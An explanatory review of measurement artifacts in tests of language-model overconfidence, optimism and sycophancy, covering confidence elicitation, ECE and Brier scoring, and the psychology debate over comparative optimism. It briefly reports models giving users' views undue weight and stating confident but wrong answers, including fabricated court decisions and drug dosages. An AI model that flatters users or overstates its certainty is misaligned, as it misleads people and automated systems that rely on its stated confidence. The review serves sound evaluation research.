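# Measurement artifacts in tests of language model overconfidence, optimism and sycophancy

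## What a language model's self-report is and when an error in it counts as bias

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A self-report is a statement the model produces about itself or its answer, such as "I am 90% sure", "I can solve this" or "my draft is the better of the two". Researchers have compared self-reports with what actually happened and, based on these comparisons, have described language models as overconfident, optimistic, sycophantic (giving a user's view more weight than the evidence for it warrants) and partial to their own work.

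Calling a language model overconfident, optimistic or sycophantic rests on a test, and some tests would give the same result for a respondent without that tendency. Psychologists have argued for years over whether people really are too optimistic or whether the usual questionnaire makes level-headed people look that way. The same doubt applies to language models. Resolving it starts with identifying which quantity a test measures, because "the model's confidence" can refer to several.

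### Where a confidence comes from

Confidence here means the probability a model gives that its answer is correct, or that it will succeed at a task. The simplest way to get this probability is to prompt the model for an answer and a percentage, such as "73%". A prompt can also ask for ordinary wording such as "probably", which researchers then have to convert into a number. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) did this by asking native speakers of seven languages to mark a lower and an upper probability for each phrase.

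Researchers can also measure a model's confidence from the probabilities it computes instead of from its wording. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D, rescale them to add up to one, and take the largest as the confidence. Open questions have no answer letters, so *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, had models propose an answer and then evaluate whether it was true. The paper calls the resulting probability P(True).

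Researchers can also measure a model's confidence by asking it the same question many times and counting how often it gives each answer. Terranova and colleagues drew ten samples per question, so if the model chose option B in seven of them, its confidence in B was 70%.

These methods often disagree. Terranova and colleagues compared them on 23 variants of openly available models. On multiple-choice questions, the probability of the option letter matched accuracy best, followed by agreement among samples, verbal hedges and stated percentages. When they removed the answer options and checked a smaller set of models, hedges matched accuracy slightly better than token probabilities did. In the small models that *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) covers, average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than token probability for the same answers.

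It is tempting to treat the token probability as the model's real belief and the stated number as a bad copy of it. An experiment by Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, makes that hard to maintain. They took five models and four sets of questions, which gives 20 combinations, and held each model's answers fixed. Then they read the token probability of each answer twice, once after the bare question and once after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The average went from 0.149 to 0.732. After the bare question it lay below the models' accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations; after the original prompt it lay above accuracy in all 20. So the same model, with the same answers, comes out underconfident or overconfident depending on the text that sits in front of the answer. (Response scales and the wording of the request matter too.)

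### Scoring ten answers

Overconfidence is a model's mean confidence minus its accuracy, and a negative result means underconfidence. Suppose a model answers ten questions. It states 90% confidence in five of its answers, and three of those are right. It states 70% confidence in the other five, and two of those are right. Its mean confidence is 80% and its accuracy is 50%, so its overconfidence is 30 percentage points. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, applied this measure to 11 models over several sets of questions. Mean confidence was 88% and 79% of answers were correct, an overconfidence of 9 points.

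A model is calibrated if its accuracy matches its stated confidence at every level, so that, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Its average confidence can equal its overall accuracy without this being true. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of how far a model falls short. To compute it, a researcher sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the absolute gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. If a model's answers fall into two groups, one with 90% confidence and 60% accuracy and the other with 70% confidence and 40% accuracy, both gaps are 30 points and the ECE is 0.30.

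The Brier score can be calculated without grouping the answers. It is the mean of (p − y)², where p is the confidence in an answer and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At 90% confidence, a right answer adds 0.01 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 70%, they add 0.09 and 0.49. The total for the ten answers is 3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49 = 3.30, which gives a Brier score of 0.33. Lower is better, so this model did worse than one that wrote "50%" every time, which would have scored 0.25.

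That flat "50%" matches the overall accuracy exactly, so its ECE is a perfect zero even though it gives no information about which answers to trust. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out this weakness of the ECE in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. They note that the Brier score doesn't have it, because its expected value is lowest only when the reported probabilities match the true ones.

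Neither score shows the direction of the error, though, because the ECE takes absolute values and the Brier score takes squares. The table compares the worked example (model A) with two other invented models.

| Model | Ten answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | five at 90%, 3 right; five at 70%, 2 right | 80% | 50% | +30 points | 0.30 | 0.33 |
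| B | five at 10%, 2 right; five at 30%, 3 right | 20% | 50% | −30 points | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| C | five at 90%, 3 right; five at 50%, 4 right | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

Models A and B have opposite faults but identical scores on both unsigned measures, so the ECE alone cannot show that a model is overconfident. Model C is badly calibrated, but its signed gap is zero because its errors at the two levels cancel, so the signed gap alone cannot show that a model is calibrated.

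*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 tied for the best Brier score, 0.103, but its signed gap showed underconfidence on all four types of question in the test.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) report an error of the opposite sign in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis and give its probability of resolving each one. After an audit, 87 problems counted. The mean stated probability was 0.617, but the model solved only 9 of the 87 (0.103), so it was overconfident by 51 percentage points. The ECE was almost the same, at 0.513, because confidence exceeded the success rate in every group and no errors cancelled out. The Brier score was 0.351. The probabilities still had some use for ranking, since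 a solved problem had a higher stated probability than an unsolved one about 71% of the time. But the model had picked the problems itself and kept only those it rated at 50% or better, and this selection can widen the gap on its own.

It is hard to tell how much of the 51-point gap in the mathematics study comes from the model and how much from the test, because results for the same model family vary widely between tasks. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on telling real face photographs from generated ones, and GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by only +0.1 points. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), the same model stated about 98% confidence when answering questions with documents and got about 82% right, a gap of about 16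 points. The three figures are not strictly comparable, since the mathematics study used a different version of the model and asked for a forecast before the attempt. Even so, any figure for GPT-5.6's overconfidence should be reported with the name of the test.

### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

Psychologists used "overconfidence" in several senses before anyone applied the word to software. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy sorted the research by three of these senses and used a ten-item quiz to illustrate each.

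- *Overestimation* is thinking you did better than you did. A student believes he got five answers right and got three.
- *Overplacement* is rating yourself higher relative to others than the results justify. A student guesses that her score was the best in the class when half the class beat her.
- *Overprecision* is excessive certainty about where the truth lies. A hundred students are each at least 90% sure of having scored below five, and 20 of them scored above five.

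Overprecision is distinct from overestimation because a person can be too sure that they did *badly*, as the students in the overprecision example are. An overprecise person considers too narrow a range of values likely, whether their estimate is high or low. When studies ask people for a range that should contain the right number 90% of the time, the range typically contains it less than half the time.

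Most tests of language models ask, after each question, "how sure are you of this answer?" Moore and Healy found the same format in about 74% of the human studies of overestimation, and they showed that it cannot be used to distinguish overestimation from overprecision. Their example is the question "Is absinthe a liqueur or a precious stone?" A person who is too sure of having answered correctly overestimates their performance and is also too certain of a belief about absinthe, which is overprecision. Nor can anyone be too sure of having answered incorrectly, because a person who was certain that "precious stone" was wrong would have answered "liqueur".

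An answer can only be right or wrong, so a single probability p fully describes a belief about it. If right counts as 1 and wrong as 0, the belief's average is p and its variance, a measure of spread, is p(1 − p). Between 50% and 100%, any increase in p therefore both raises the average and narrows the spread. In a belief about a total score, the average and spread can vary separately. For example, "about seven out of ten, give or take three" and "seven, give or take one" have the same average but differ in precision.

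To address this, Moore and Healy asked about a whole set of questions. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tried a version of this method, telling models to answer ten questions and estimate how many they had got right. On expert-level physics, GPT-4o's calibration error was 32 points with this method, compared with 43 when it gave its confidence in each answer. Llama 3 70B's error barely changed (46 compared with 47), but Claude 3 Sonnet's rose from 56 to 65. Asking for a total evidently doesn't solve the problem by itself. A single total also omits the spread of scores the model expects, so a full separation would require the model to give a range or a probability for each possible score.

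Overconfidence, measured as mean confidence minus accuracy, mixes overestimation and overprecision when a model gives its confidence one answer at a time. It does not measure overplacement, which requires someone else's results for comparison.

### When an error counts as bias

If a model gives 90% probability to a wrong answer, that one error doesn't show whether the model is biased. Hahn and Harris (2014) reviewed how psychologists use the word "bias" and found it applied to outcomes and to processes, and to simple mistakes as well as systematic ones, often with no stated standard for an unbiased judgment. Statisticians define the term more clearly, as the expected value of an estimate minus the true value. This is the error that remains after chance differences between samples average out.

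Bias in this sense is not always a fault, because mean squared error equals bias squared plus variance. Hahn and Harris work through a case in which an estimate biased toward the middle is closer to the truth on average than an unbiased one that varies more. Identifying this kind of bias requires a true value to compare with and enough repetitions to distinguish systematic error from chance.

In tests of language models, an artifact is a result produced by the way something is measured rather than by the property the test names. A genuine bias is a directional error that depends on that property (the self, good outcomes, the user's view) and remains when researchers control the features of the test. A measured gap can include both. For example, 20 points of a 30-point gap might be artifact and 10 genuine bias.

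Researchers can separate bias from measurement artifacts by working out what score the test would give an unbiased respondent, a hypothetical or simulated answerer without the bias in question. If that score is zero, a positive score from a real model is evidence of bias. Often it is not zero. For example, suppose a respondent has exactly a 70% chance of being right on each of ten unrelated questions and reports 70% each time. It is perfectly calibrated, but about 15% of the time it will get five or fewer right and appear overconfident by at least 20 percentage points. More questions would fix this problem, but other artifacts remain however many questions the test includes.

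A genuine bias in a language model is a directional tendency left by training. Psychologists have often explained human biases by motives, such as believing something flattering because it is pleasant to believe, but this definition does not depend on whether the model has motives or feelings.

There is decent evidence that training leaves such tendencies. Developers first train a model to predict text, then adjust it further, partly by rewarding preferred answers. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compares models before and after this second stage on 22,267 factual queries. It reports that the expected calibration error (ECE) of Mistral-Nemo-12B rose from 0.017 to 0.264, with the later version strongly overconfident. According to prior work reviewed in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), one cause is that the scoring models used to assign rewards tend to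 favour confident answers whether or not they are correct.

Many things differ at once in a before-and-after comparison. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) gives better evidence of cause by training the same small models under different reward rules. Rewarding only correct answers left the most overconfidence in Qwen 2.5 (3B), while rules based on the Brier score left that model well calibrated. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) describes the bias without referring to motive, by locating a compact group of components in instruction-tuned models that raise stated confidence whether or not the answer is right.

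The size and even the direction of the training effect depend on which measure of confidence one uses. Terranova and colleagues found that instruction tuning, a common part of the second stage, worsened the calibration of token probabilities and of agreement among samples but improved the calibration of stated confidence. The claim that post-training makes models overconfident is therefore too broad.

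Finding an artifact changes the explanation of a wrong number, but the number is still wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that people adjust their trust to how confident an answer sounds. Their examples include fabricated court decisions and incorrect drug dosages that models gave without any sign of doubt. Automated systems that use a model's stated confidence to decide whether to act or ask a human face the same risk. A user who relies on model A's "90%" will be wrong two times in five, whether the cause is a tendency left by training or a batch of unusually hard questions. The cause matters a great deal to a developer, who might otherwise retrain a model to remove a tendency it never had.

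## How unbiased people can look optimistic

The best-studied example of a test that can make unbiased people look biased comes from research on human optimism. Unrealistic optimism means expecting better outcomes than the evidence warrants. Since 1980 psychologists have mostly measured it by the comparison method, asking people how their own chances compare with the average person's. This seems to let psychologists detect bias using only arithmetic about averages, without knowing anyone's real risk. Critics accept the arithmetic but argue that real questionnaires rarely meet the conditions it requires.

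### The arithmetic of average risk

The psychologist Neil Weinstein introduced the method in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980). In the main study, 258 college students estimated how much their own chances of experiencing each of 42 events differed from their classmates'. The good events included owning a home and living past 80, and the bad ones included divorce, lung cancer and a heart attack before 40. Overall, the students rated their own chances as above average for the good events and below average for the bad ones.

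A student who rates her risk of lung cancer as below average may be right, perhaps because she doesn't smoke, so her answer alone cannot show a bias. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd (2001), in *Do Moderators of the Optimistic Bias Affect Personal or Target Risk Estimates?*, explain that many researchers therefore define the bias for groups, since not everyone can be less at risk than average.

Suppose four students have a 2%, 4%, 6% and 28% risk of some illness. The average is 10%, so their differences from the average are −8, −6, −4 and +18 points, which add up to zero. The same holds for any group, so if all its members report their differences accurately, the mean of their reports will be zero. A mean below zero therefore indicates an error, which researchers have called optimism when the event is bad.

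Three of these four students really are below average, so counting how many say they are would not show whether they are biased. The overview *Optimistic bias* acknowledges that a majority can be on one side of the mean only if the distribution is "highly skewed". The risk of a serious misfortune is often skewed, with a few people at high risk and many at low risk. The method can therefore work only if the answers capture how far each person is from the average. The most popular scale has seven points, from −3 (much less likely than the average person) to +3 (much more likely).

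### Three sources of false optimism

Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events: a cautionary note*, found that the comparison method could show optimism even if nobody were biased. They traced this to three statistical mechanisms: scale attenuation, minority undersampling and base-rate regression. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, restated the argument with a thought experiment about lung cancer, which they took to affect about 6% of people in the UK.

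Scale attenuation arises because the answer scale is too short. Imagine people who know their own future perfectly. The 6% who will get the disease circle +3. The other 94% have no risk at all, against an average of 6%, and might modestly circle −1. The mean answer is

0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76.

A researcher would read −0.76 as optimism, although every respondent knew the truth and reported it as well as the scale allowed. If they had answered in percentage points, their answers would have averaged zero, because the future patients are 94 points above the average risk and everyone else is 6 points below it (0.06 × 94 − 0.94 × 6 = 0). To balance a −1 from the healthy majority, the future patients would have to circle a number near +16, but the scale stops at +3.

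The exact figure depends on how the healthy majority answers. If all of them circled 0, the mean would be +0.18 and the group would look slightly pessimistic. The mean turns negative once about one in five of them circles −1. If all of them circle −1, the mean for an event that affects a share *b* of people is 3*b* − (1 − *b*), or 4*b* − 1. That gives −0.60 for a 10% event and −0.96 for a 1% event, so the group looks more optimistic when the misfortune is rarer, even though everyone answers honestly.

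Some direct evidence suggests that scale length matters. Harris and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Otten and van der Pligt, who found more comparative optimism on a scale from −4 to +4 than on one from −100 to +100. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd cite the same experiment, along with a study that conflicts with it.

Minority undersampling can occur even with a perfect scale. The differences add up to zero across the whole population, but a survey reaches only a sample. If a disease strikes 6% of people, a random sample of 100 will contain six future patients on average. By the binomial distribution, it will contain fewer than six about 44% of the time and more than six about 39% of the time. With five future patients instead of six, the mean in the thought experiment falls from −0.76 to −0.80. This imbalance is larger in smaller samples. A class of 25 will contain 1.5 future patients on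 average, but about 55% of such classes will contain fewer than that.

Undersampling skews the typical sample but not the long-run average. Samples with too many future patients are less common than samples with too few, but they miss by more, so the average over many samples is exactly six per hundred. Counting how many studies lean towards optimism could therefore mislead a reviewer, but averaging the results of all the studies would not, provided the scale is adequate and no studies are missing. The shift, 0.04 of a point in this example, is also small compared with the effect of the scale.

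Base-rate regression begins when people misjudge the average person's risk. Their estimates of probabilities contain errors, and because a probability cannot go below 0% or above 100%, these errors tend to pull the average estimate towards the middle. People therefore tend to overestimate how common rare events are. Suppose they believe that the 6% disease affects 12% of people. This mistake is realistic, since students surveyed by Harris and colleagues thought on average that 12.6 out of 100 women in their year would get lung cancer.

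A hypothetical medical test is positive for 80% of people who will get the disease and 20% of those who won't. A positive result is therefore four times as likely for a future patient as for anyone else, which statisticians call a likelihood ratio of 4:1. If 1,000 people take the test and 60 of them will get the disease, 48 of those 60 test positive, as do 188 of the other 940. In total, 236 people test positive and 764 test negative.

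Bayes' theorem is the correct way to combine a test result with a base rate (the share of people an event affects). For this test, it multiplies the odds by four after a positive result and divides them by four after a negative one. A person who believes the base rate is 12% starts from odds of 12 to 88. A positive result changes the odds to 48 to 88, a probability of 35.3%, and a negative result changes them to 3 to 88, a probability of 3.3%.

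| Test result | People | Own risk, using the true 6% | Own risk, using the mistaken 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 236 | 20.3% | 35.3% |
| Negative | 764 | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| Average of all 1,000 | | 6.0% | 10.8% |

With the mistaken base rate, people put their own risk at 10.8% on average, far above the true 6%. In absolute terms they are too pessimistic. But they think the average person's risk is 12%, so in comparison with that person they look optimistic by 1.2 points. The gap appears because a disease that really affected 12% would have produced 272 positive tests, not 236. Reassuring results are more common than their picture of the world implies. (Psychologists have also proposed a separate mechanism, differential regression, in which estimates about other people are more regressive than estimates about oneself.)

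All three mechanisms work only if people know something that sets them apart from the average. Someone with no such information should answer 0. This information can come from family history or personal control. A non-smoker has a good reason to report a below-average risk of lung cancer, because the average includes smokers. Many studies have found more comparative optimism about events that people feel they can control, and unbiased respondents would show that pattern too.

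The mean of −0.76 is an extreme case, since nobody knows their medical future perfectly. If the same 1,000 people know only their test results and the correct base rate, and those who tested positive circle +3 while the rest circle −1, the mean is only about −0.06. If those who tested positive cautiously circle +1 instead, it is −0.53. The thought experiment proves that the artifact can be large, but its size in a given survey depends on what respondents know and how they use the scale, which a standard questionnaire doesn't record.

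### The test with rare good events

The statistical mechanisms push answers about rare events below zero whether the event is good or bad, because most people will not experience a given rare event. Researchers can tell these mechanisms apart from genuine optimism, which would push answers about good and bad events in opposite directions.

| Event | If the result is an artifact | If people are genuinely optimistic |
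|---|---|---|
| Rare and bad (lung cancer) | below average, looks optimistic | below average |
| Rare and good (national fame) | below average, looks pessimistic | above average |
| Common and bad (a bout of flu) | above average, looks pessimistic | below average |
| Common and good (owning a home) | above average, looks optimistic | above average |

The two explanations predict the same results for rare bad events and common good ones, which are the events researchers had mostly used. Harris and colleagues make this point about Weinstein's good events, such as owning a home. They also quote a 2008 paper in which Hoorens, Smits and Shepperd reached the same conclusion about the whole field. Their conclusion carries some weight because Shepperd later helped write the main defence of optimism research.

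In the first of their five studies, Harris and colleagues revised Weinstein's questionnaire to make the good events rarer. For example, "living past 80" became "living past 90". The 102 participants, all female undergraduates at Cardiff University, rated 40 events on a scale from −5 to +5, which should reduce scale attenuation. They also rated how desirable and how controllable each event was, and estimated how many out of 100 women in their year would experience it.

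The mean answer for the bad events was −0.32, the familiar "optimistic" result. For the good events it was −0.46, so the students also thought good things were less likely to happen to them than to the average student. The pattern is clearest in the questions about starting salaries. The students thought that 53 in 100 would start on more than £20,000, and rated their own chances slightly above average (+0.40). They thought that 26 in 100 would start on more than £30,000 and 13 in 100 on more than £40,000, and the mean answers fell to −0.84 and −1.38. Wishful thinking doesn't easily explain why people would be hopeful about the smallest of these salaries and gloomy about the largest.

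Marrying a film star had the lowest mean answer among the bad events (−1.84), and marrying a millionaire had the lowest among the good ones (−1.52). The students were nearly indifferent to both, rating marrying a film star as slightly undesirable, but they thought each was the rarest event in its group.

A bias towards optimism might still have existed alongside the artifact, so Harris and colleagues tested for one using regression, which estimates the contribution of each factor while holding the others fixed. Perceived frequency accounted for 58% of the variation between events. Controllability added 6%, and the combination of controllability and desirability another 4%. Desirability on its own added nothing detectable. Its coefficient was −0.06 (standard error 0.08), compared with +0.56 for frequency. These results are consistent with a positive effect of about 0.1 scale points per standard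 deviation of desirability, but not a much larger one.

In a small follow-up, 84 Cardiff students rated seven common bad events, and the mean answer was +0.46. They expected to be worse off than average, which is what the artifact would produce.

### Egocentrism as a rival explanation

Psychologists had already noticed this dependence on frequency and explained it without the statistical artifact. According to the egocentrism account, people who compare themselves with others think mainly about themselves. For example, a person asked about living past 100 thinks "I probably won't" and forgets that the average person probably won't either. This account leads to the same four predictions as the artifact.

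Kruger and Burrus (2004), in *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)*, asked 50 students at the University of Illinois about 28 events, seven for each combination of common or rare and good or bad. Students tended to rate their own chances as above average for common events and below average for rare ones, and this pattern held for 27 of the 28 events. On a scale from −3 to +3, the mean rating was +0.45 for common events and −1.06 for rare ones. Desirability had a smaller effect, with means of −0.03 for good events and −0.48 for bad ones.

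A skewed distribution could explain this, since most people can in fact be below the mean. So in a second study, 101 students compared themselves with the median person instead of the average one. The median person was described as someone more likely than half of the students to experience the event and less likely than the other half. No more than half of a group can be below its median, yet the pattern appeared for 35 of 36 events.

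Scale attenuation has difficulty explaining this. In the lung cancer example, the median person will not get the disease, so 94% of respondents should answer "the same" and 6% "more likely". The mean should therefore be above zero, and attenuation cannot make it negative. Attenuation could still explain the result if the students read the definition of the median student but thought of an average one anyway. Otherwise the result favours egocentrism.

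Another piece of evidence for egocentrism can appear even when people don't neglect others' chances. Kruger and Burrus also asked students to estimate their own chances and the average person's chances separately. The students' comparisons followed their estimates for themselves much more closely than their estimates for the average person, and Kruger and Burrus concluded that people give too little weight to others. Harris and colleagues took published estimates of personal and average risk and divided one by the other, a reasonable way to compare them that neglects neither. The ratio still had a stronger partial correlation with people's own risk (−0.81) than with the average risk (0.65).

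Chambers, Windschitl and Suls (2003), in *Egocentrism, Event Frequency, and Comparative Optimism*, varied how common the same events were by changing the period in which they could happen. They asked 52 University of Iowa students about 16 events over either a short or a long period, such as buying a dream home within 6 years or within 32. Other students estimated that about 24 in 100 people would experience the events over the short periods and 51 in 100 over the long ones. On a scale from −4 to +4, answers averaged −0.64 for short periods and +0.66 for long ones.

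But the effect of desirability was just as large, +0.69 for good events and −0.67 for bad ones. Chambers and colleagues regarded this as consistent with a motive to stay optimistic. Perceived control might also explain it, because students felt they had more control over the good events, and control gives people legitimate reasons to differ from the average. In the third study by Chambers and colleagues, desirability still predicted the answers in a regression. Harris and colleagues consider their null result more reliable because they collected all the ratings from the same people, whereas Chambers and colleagues used one group for the comparisons and another for the characteristics of the events.

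The separate estimates that Kruger and Burrus collected also suggest that some optimism remains to be explained. Rating the average person separately makes a respondent think about that person, which should remove egocentrism. When Kruger and Burrus subtracted the rating for the average person from the student's rating for themselves, they got +0.85 for common good events, +0.19 for rare good ones, −0.32 for common bad ones and −0.77 for rare bad ones. All four differences point towards optimism. The figure for rare good events is small, but base-rate regression would have made it negative.

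If egocentrism is the right explanation, people do make an error that depends on the self, but it doesn't depend on whether the outcome is good, so "optimism" is the wrong name for it. Egocentrism may not be an error in every case, since giving more weight to what one knows best can be sensible. Harris and colleagues note that some egocentrism can make predictions about two-person contests more accurate, although people usually overdo it.

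### When everyone has the same information

With real events, researchers cannot know what each respondent knows about their own risk. Harris and colleagues avoided this problem in their other four studies by giving participants the information. Some participants judged a risk to themselves and others judged the identical risk to someone else. The two estimates have the same correct answer, and neither the scale nor the sampling of future patients can create a difference between the groups. If people are optimistic, those judging their own risk should give lower estimates.

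In the second study, 96 female students at Cardiff looked at a grid that represented hospital beds. Black squares stood for beds contaminated with an often fatal virus, and they made up 5%, 52% or 95% of the grid. Half of the students estimated their own chance of getting a contaminated bed, and the other half estimated the chance for a student called Sarah. Estimates for oneself were slightly higher, although the difference could easily be chance. The data were 11, 8 and 6 times more likely if there was no difference than if the students were optimistic, for the 5%, 52% and 95% grids.

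A null result could mean that participants didn't care about an imaginary hospital. The third study, with 389 Americans recruited online, therefore included a comparison that earlier work suggested would produce an effect. Participants judged how likely it was that four throws of a die would produce at least two sixes, and that a container dropped from the air would land on a watercourse. Some participants were told the outcomes would be serious (a loss of $100, or poisoned drinking water that would kill thousands), and others were told they would be harmless. The victim was either the participant or someone else.

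People rated the serious outcomes as more likely than the harmless ones. Psychologists call this a severity effect, and it is roughly the reverse of optimism. The ratings did not reliably depend on whether the victim was the rater or someone else. The data were 10 times more likely under an explanation based on severity alone than under one that also included a difference between self and other.

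In the fourth study, which used real money, an experimenter approached 200 people on the campus of University College London and described a game in which a player draws four times from a bag of six counters, one of them red, returning the counter after each draw. Some participants received £5 and would lose it if red came up at least once, others judged the risk for another player, and for the rest the draw had no consequences. The mean estimate of the chance of drawing red at least once was 45.7% when money could be lost and 37.2% when it could not. The true probability is 1 − (5/6)⁴, or about 52%, so the severity effect brought estimates closer to the true probability without making them too high.

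Many participants in that study seemed surprised that they could keep the money, so the threat of losing it may not have felt real. For the fifth study, Harris and colleagues hid the £5 in an envelope with a signed form confirming that the money now belonged to the participant. They approached 240 people and kept 189 who understood who would play and who would lose. This time there was no overall severity effect. When money was at stake, people gave higher estimates for themselves than for another player, which is pessimism. Harris and colleagues could not explain why the two studies differed and suspected chance. In both studies, the data were about ten times more likely if there was no difference between estimates for oneself and for another player than if people were optimistic.

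The four experiments are strong evidence against the idea that people lower their estimate of a probability simply because a bad outcome would happen to them. They don't rule out other sources of optimism. Outside the laboratory, people have to find their own evidence, and they might look harder for the reassuring kind. Harris and colleagues accept this. A possible loss of £5 is also much less serious than a heart attack, and they invite others to test more extreme outcomes.

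### What the criticism leaves standing

Weinstein joined Shepperd, Klein and Waters in a reply to the 2011 critique, *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism* (2013). They divided unrealistic optimism into four types, according to how researchers measure it:

- *Absolute, individual:* a person's estimate is rosier than their own outcome or a calculated risk. A smoker says 5% when a medical risk calculator gives 20%.
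- *Absolute, group:* a group's average prediction is rosier than what happens to the group. Students expect a mean mark of 75 and get 65.
- *Comparative, individual:* a person claims a better position relative to others than the facts support. A man with a high calculated risk says he is safer than average.
- *Comparative, group:* a group's mean answer on a comparison scale departs from zero in the optimistic direction.

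They argued that the criticisms apply mainly to comparative optimism in groups, because the other three types use a standard outside the respondents' own answers. Even for group comparisons, they considered the problems "not nearly as problematic as they might seem".

Harris and colleagues agreed with the classification and limited their conclusions accordingly. They disputed the claim about size because, in their first study, desirability explained nothing once they controlled for frequency. They also pointed out that most research on optimism concerns the one type the criticism applies to.

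Researchers kept using the comparison method. *Comparative Optimism, Self-Superiority, Egocentric Impact Perception and Health Information Seeking* covers more than 8,600 people during the COVID-19 pandemic. Respondents rated themselves less likely than others to catch the virus (by 0.80 standard deviations) and to become severely ill (by 0.35). A sample this large practically eliminates minority undersampling, but it doesn't remove the artifacts caused by the response scale or by mistaken base rates. Respondents also felt they had much more control over infection than over its severity, which partly explained the difference between the two results.

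The artifact could explain the optimism if respondents thought infection was rare, but not if they thought most people would catch the virus, because it would then predict answers above average. *Temporal aspects of unrealistic optimism and robustness of this bias*, which followed people through the same pandemic, also treats the belief that one's own future will be better than other people's as an established bias.

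Comparing estimates with actual risk avoids the problem, but Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd found in 2001 that few studies had done it. In those studies, people seemed to overestimate other people's risk more than they underestimated their own, as one would expect from base-rate regression. This matters for public health because a campaign that corrects people's beliefs about other people's risk may not change what they do about their own.

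The best evidence for optimism that doesn't depend on people comparing themselves with others comes from American football. Simmons and Massey (2012), in *Is Optimism Real?*, asked 770 fans to predict the winner of one game. About half predicted a game involving their favourite team, and the rest predicted a game between two teams that were neither their favourite nor their least favourite. The fans could not influence the result, and the bookmakers' point spread showed which team was more likely to win.

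Compared with neutral fans, supporters of the stronger team had about 4.5 times the odds of picking that team to win, and supporters of the weaker team had about a fifth of the odds. To find out whether fans were just being loyal, Simmons and Massey promised some of them $5 for a correct prediction and others $50. Among supporters, 81% of those promised $5 picked their own team, as did 76% of those promised $50, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect also held among the 313 participants who, by every indication, believed their own predictions.

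Hahn and Harris do not deny that such predictions are wrong in a consistent direction, but they doubt that desire distorts the judgment itself. They think a fan may reason fairly from one-sided evidence. They cite a study of football World Cups in which an apparent effect of wishful thinking turned out to come from where people's attention had been directed. Supporters presumably hear more about their own team than about its opponent, so comparing them with neutral fans cannot separate the effect of wanting a team to win from the effect of knowing more about it. Studying fans who had followed a team closely but wanted it to lose would help separate the two. Until someone does this, defenders of optimism can claim that people sometimes expect better results for their own side than the evidence warrants, even with money at stake. A mean below zero on Weinstein's kind of scale is not enough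 to show this.

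## Asking a model to compare itself with others

An early example of the comparison method applied to language models is *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), which tests 20 models for 30 biases, including optimism. The optimism test describes a good or bad situation and asks, in two separate conversations, how likely it is for an abstract subject and for the model itself. The model picks an answer from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The difference counts as optimism if the model gives itself a larger chance of the good situation, or a smaller chance of the bad one, than it gives the abstract subject.

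Asking a model for separate estimates of itself and the other party is sounder than asking for a single comparison, because the model has to produce a figure for the other party. The problems are in the test items and the scoring.

### Events that cannot happen to software

Malberg and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the situations in their tests, based on 200 scenarios about managers. In one scenario, a clinical operations manager at a drug company decides whether to go ahead with the next phase of a trial. Each scenario has five test cases, so each model takes 1,000 optimism tests. Malberg and colleagues read ten test cases per bias to check that the generated text followed its instructions, but a test case could pass this check and still describe something that could never happen to a language model.

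Suppose a test asks how likely a heart attack from overwork is for an abstract manager and for the model itself. Answers of 10% for the manager and 0% for the model are both defensible, because a model can't have one, but the test counts them as optimism. For a pay rise, answers of 30% and 0% are just as defensible and count as pessimism. These false readings cancel only if the test contains as many impossible good events as impossible bad ones. A model might also interpret the question as a request to play the manager, in which case its answer is about a fictional person.

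The score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one. The table shows the score for four invented pairs of answers about a bad situation.

| Answer for the abstract subject | Answer for the model itself | Difference | Optimism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 10 points | 0.14 |
| 50% | 40% | 10 points | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0% | 10 points | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0% | 90 points | 1.00 |

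A ten-point difference can therefore score anything from 0.10 to the maximum, and 0% paired with any higher answer always scores the maximum. The coarse answer scale makes this worse for rare events. If a model's best estimates are 6% for the other party and 4% for itself, the nearest available answers are 10% and 0%, so a two-point gap gets the maximum score. Estimates of 14% and 6% are eight points apart, but both round to 10% and the score is zero.

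GPT-4o's average optimism score was 0.14, but the average alone doesn't show whether the model was optimistic. A consistent gap between 60% and 70% in the optimistic direction would produce that score. So would a model with no optimism that gave equal answers for itself and others in six cases out of seven and, in the seventh, correctly gave itself a 0% chance of a bad event that can't happen to software.

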